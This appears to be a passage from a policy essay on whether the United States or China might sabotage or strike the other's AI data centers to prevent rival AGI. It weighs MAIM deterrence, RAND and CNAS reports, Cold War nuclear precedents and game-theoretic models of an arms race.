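Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone would need to bomb a data center. Their model for secret sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which would help hide an attack.

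Sabotage that can pass for an ordinary fault is useful for delaying a rival but less useful for deterring one. MAIM works only if each side knows the other is ready to sabotage it, and a company that blames a failed run on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's intentions. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a government that expects sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

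MAIM also requires both sides to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They want governments to agree not to build such fortifications, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They also want data centers to be far from cities, and inspections to distinguish bids for dominance from everyday AI services.

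*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this standoff already exists because superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Its historical examples do not support that claim. It describes Bertrand Russell as proposing nuclear strikes, but he proposed an ultimatum that he at first expected Stalin to accept. It also cites the American government's serious interest in crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union tolerated an American monopoly for four years, though it had no way to end the monopoly by force.

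### Targets, thresholds and credibility

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. He also argues that if one country reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could use the new system to block the attack. A rival that understood this would have to strike early, while the evidence was still poor. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

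Supporters of MAIM could try to define a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried by what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. A treaty could easily state that distinction, but a foreign intelligence service would struggle to apply it, since the change from AI doing most of the research to AI doing all of it might happen inside one company within a few months. NSC-68's critical date had a similar weakness, because it depended on a clear number, two hundred Soviet bombs, that American intelligence had no way to count.

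Mazarr's objection about targets applies mainly to a campaign to destroy a whole industry. A government trying to stop one training run might need to hit only one or two sites, or none if its hackers could stop the run. Mazarr is therefore more convincing about air strikes than about sabotage.

### What CNAS proposed

According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a machine-written digest of press coverage, Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS suggested strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first, and critics widely called the idea reckless.

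None of the nine recommendations in the CNAS summary calls for strikes. The closest is for officials to rehearse how and when the United States "might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". Intervention could mean anything from chip controls to bombing, and it would be odd for such an exercise to leave out force altogether. The press therefore had some basis for raising the subject of strikes, but it reported an open question as a proposal.

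Other recommendations are for responses short of war. The advice to prepare to steal China's AGI technology assumes that the United States might let China build AGI first and then try to catch up. CNAS also recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks.

Studying an attack can make it less likely. The Harmon committee's report on bombing Soviet cities became one of the best arguments against preventive war. An exercise simulating an attack on Chinese data centers might similarly discourage American officials from attacking. But Chinese officials would not see the results, and they might judge American intentions from news coverage of the exercise.

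### What raises the pressure to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to judge how likely such an attack is. It uses four variables, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making extreme demands without fighting.

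The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country to build AGI to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as Jeffrey Ding expects, a country that has fallen behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely across all three combined. They thought a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons, while a country trying to stop a rival would be acting on a forecast.

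RAND's finding implies that the United States, as long as it is ahead, is more likely to attack than China. Niall Ferguson fears instead that China will move first. Both could be right if the danger Ferguson describes comes before anyone has AGI and the one RAND describes comes afterwards.

A change of wording in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, may also matter. The first abstract described preventive *war* as more likely to preserve a monopoly, while the second said this of preventive *attacks*. Both called the chance of war low, which is compatible with a much higher chance of sabotage short of war.

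### Scoring the United States of 1949 and 1950

The United States after Joe-1 is a useful test of the four variables because it had just lost a monopoly. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the evidence from those years, not RAND's ratings. The first variable takes up three rows.

| Variable | The American situation in 1949–50 | Pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | American cities would lose their safety from atomic attack | High |
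| Speed of the shift | NSC-68 expected the danger to become critical in about four years | Medium |
| Durability of the shift | Nobody expected the Soviets to lose the ability to make bombs | High |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Bombing would damage industry but would not stop the Soviet army or find hidden bombs | Low |
| Cost of an attack | A long war and the probable loss of Western Europe | Low |
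| Inevitability of conflict | Air Force intelligence thought the war had already begun, while the CIA doubted that Stalin wanted one | Medium to high |

Truman did not attack, even though most of the rows favored attacking. This suggests that officials should not simply add up the scores, because a larger threat does not make an attack a better idea if the attack cannot work. But this is a single case whose outcome is already known, and Anderson would have scored it differently because he thought a week of bombing would be enough.

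Early 1949 would have scored as more dangerous. The Soviets had no finished bombs to hide, and destroying the reactor near Chelyabinsk could have delayed their first test considerably. But the CIA thought the test was probably four years away and had no evidence of a graphite reactor. The United States missed its best opportunity for a preventive strike partly because it did not know the opportunity existed.

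Ignorance will not always favor peace. A RAND paper whose abstract appears in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI could lead leaders either to fear the worst and act early or to refuse a great risk for a danger they could not measure. American analysts in 1949 were confident rather than uncertain, and they wrongly believed that a Soviet bomb was a distant danger. The same sort of mistake about a Chinese AI project could make the danger seem closer than it is.

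### Why nuclear weapons still deter

James Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection is relevant to both the size of the shift and how damaging an attack would be. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He sees a conflict between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the stronger one.

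Fearon thinks AGI would not change this. He argues that even if one country built a perfect missile defense, its rival could smuggle in small bombs, and that no AGI could predict a general's route of attack if he chose it by flipping a coin in private. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds, but he considers that fanciful.

If he is right, a nuclear power that loses its AI lead is still safe from conquest, so it has much less reason to start a war. An open attack would also be far more dangerous than it would have been for Truman. In 1950 Stalin's few atomic bombs protected him less than his army did, but China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities directly.

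Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that each side might come to fear one during a crisis, and that AGI could strengthen this fear. Taiwan is the obvious place for such a crisis. A war there could lead to attacks on data centers even if it hadn't started over AI.

### What leaders believe

Fearon's argument would prevent war only if leaders accepted it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, holds that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it arrives or what it can do. He cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because the alternative seemed worse. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way.

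*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS review of arguments for and against the logic of MAIM, first examines the premise that China believes it would lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Mazarr finds little sign of this belief so far. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI well is as important as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to follow closely behind American companies, in which case it would gain more from spying on them than from sabotaging their work.

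*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives two further reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. The first reason is weakening, as Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also concede that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself explosively.

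Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Washington can only partly follow this advice, because American companies make large claims about their technology to raise money. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in an essay that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. He wants to persuade Americans to hurry, but Chinese officials can read the essay as a reason to stop them.

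### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups defenses by what they would change in an attacker's calculation. The first approach is to make an attack fail. A country can hide, harden or duplicate its data centers, protect its researchers, and avoid depending on a single site. It pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still target any remaining weak point. Making success unlikely is also not enough if an attempt costs almost nothing, as with many cyberattacks. Mueller also includes here striking the enemy's means of attack first, although this could start the war it was meant to prevent.

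The second approach is to threaten retaliation. This works best against large attacks, because the attacker could not stay anonymous and might face a nuclear response. The threat is less credible against small attacks. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough either, because a country that is losing the race might be willing to lose its own AI program to destroy a better one. Mueller and his colleagues compare this to trading a rook for a queen in chess.

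The third approach is to make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing some of the technology or letting the rival see how the leading country uses it. Such promises are hard to believe when the leading country already has a reputation for hostility, and it could break them later. Mueller thinks they work best when the benefits last only as long as both sides behave well. That would count against Aschenbrenner's plan to make China an offer only after the United States has clearly won, when China could do little to punish a broken promise.

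A government cannot fully pursue all three approaches. Protecting data centers makes an attack less useful, but leaving them vulnerable may reassure a rival, and MAIM depends on that vulnerability. Mueller sees less conflict than Hendrycks and colleagues do, because spare data centers and better repairs add little to a country's power to attack others. He seems right about a country roughly level with its rivals. A country close to superintelligence is a harder case, because protection might be all it still needs to get there.

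Better means of identifying an attacker would support all three approaches. A government needs to have these means in place before any sabotage happens, roughly as the US detection flights were already under way when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### What secrecy changes

The reasons that kept the United States from attacking in 1950 apply very differently to an air strike and to a secret cyberattack.

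| Reason against war in 1950 | Open strike on data centers today | Secret sabotage today |
|---|---|---|
| The attack would not end the threat | Still holds | Holds, though the attacker may want only a delay |
| The enemy could do great harm in return | Stronger than in 1950, because of nuclear weapons | Weak if the victim cannot tell who did it |
| Americans and their allies would find a surprise attack repugnant | Still holds | Mostly fails, since few people might die and the public might never know |
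| The country could build up its own strength instead | Still holds | Holds, but a government could do both |

NSC-68 objected to a surprise attack partly because Americans and Europeans would have to live with responsibility for it. A president could order sabotage without their support or even their knowledge. Eisenhower could also reject preventive war as a whole, as he did in 1954, because everyone could recognize a war. Sabotage is harder to rule out this way because no clear line separates the first act of sabotage from the ordinary spying that governments do constantly.

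Secrecy also changes the break-even calculation for preventive war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sabotage would do the attacker 1 unit of harm and a later war would do 100. Sabotage is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that war by more than one percentage point. But if the sabotage has a one-in-ten chance of starting the war, its expected harm rises to 11 units, so it has to cut the chance of a later war by more than 11 points.

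A single act of sabotage would probably not achieve much. It might ruin months of work, but the researchers would still know how to redo that work, and the rival would keep its earlier models. No attack could recall the Chinese models whose weights are already public. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and the risk of exposure would grow. If each operation had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once in five operations would be 41 per cent.

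Governments may still be more tempted by sabotage than this arithmetic suggests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike to the model worsens the outcome. Repeating the game also worsens it, although repetition often helps players cooperate.

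Root's result depends on the payoffs, as does the prisoner's dilemma that Field attributed to von Neumann. It holds only if a state gains more than it loses by sabotaging even a rival who holds back. That is more plausible for a cyberattack than for an atomic war, so the failure of von Neumann's prediction gives little reassurance about AI sabotage. When Root adds the shared dangers of misuse and loss of control, cooperation becomes possible because each country then has something to lose from the race itself.

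A government that fears losing its lead could also rush out its own AI instead of attacking. A commentary from the Lowy Institute in Australia predicts that Washington and Beijing will each be tempted to launch unfinished and unsafe systems to keep the other from launching first. Truman's response in 1950 was closer to this than to an attack. He ordered preparations to produce a hydrogen bomb that nobody yet knew how to build. That haste mostly used up money and reactor capacity. If Rendall and colleagues are right about the danger of losing control, launching an unsafe superintelligence could harm every country, including the one that launched it.
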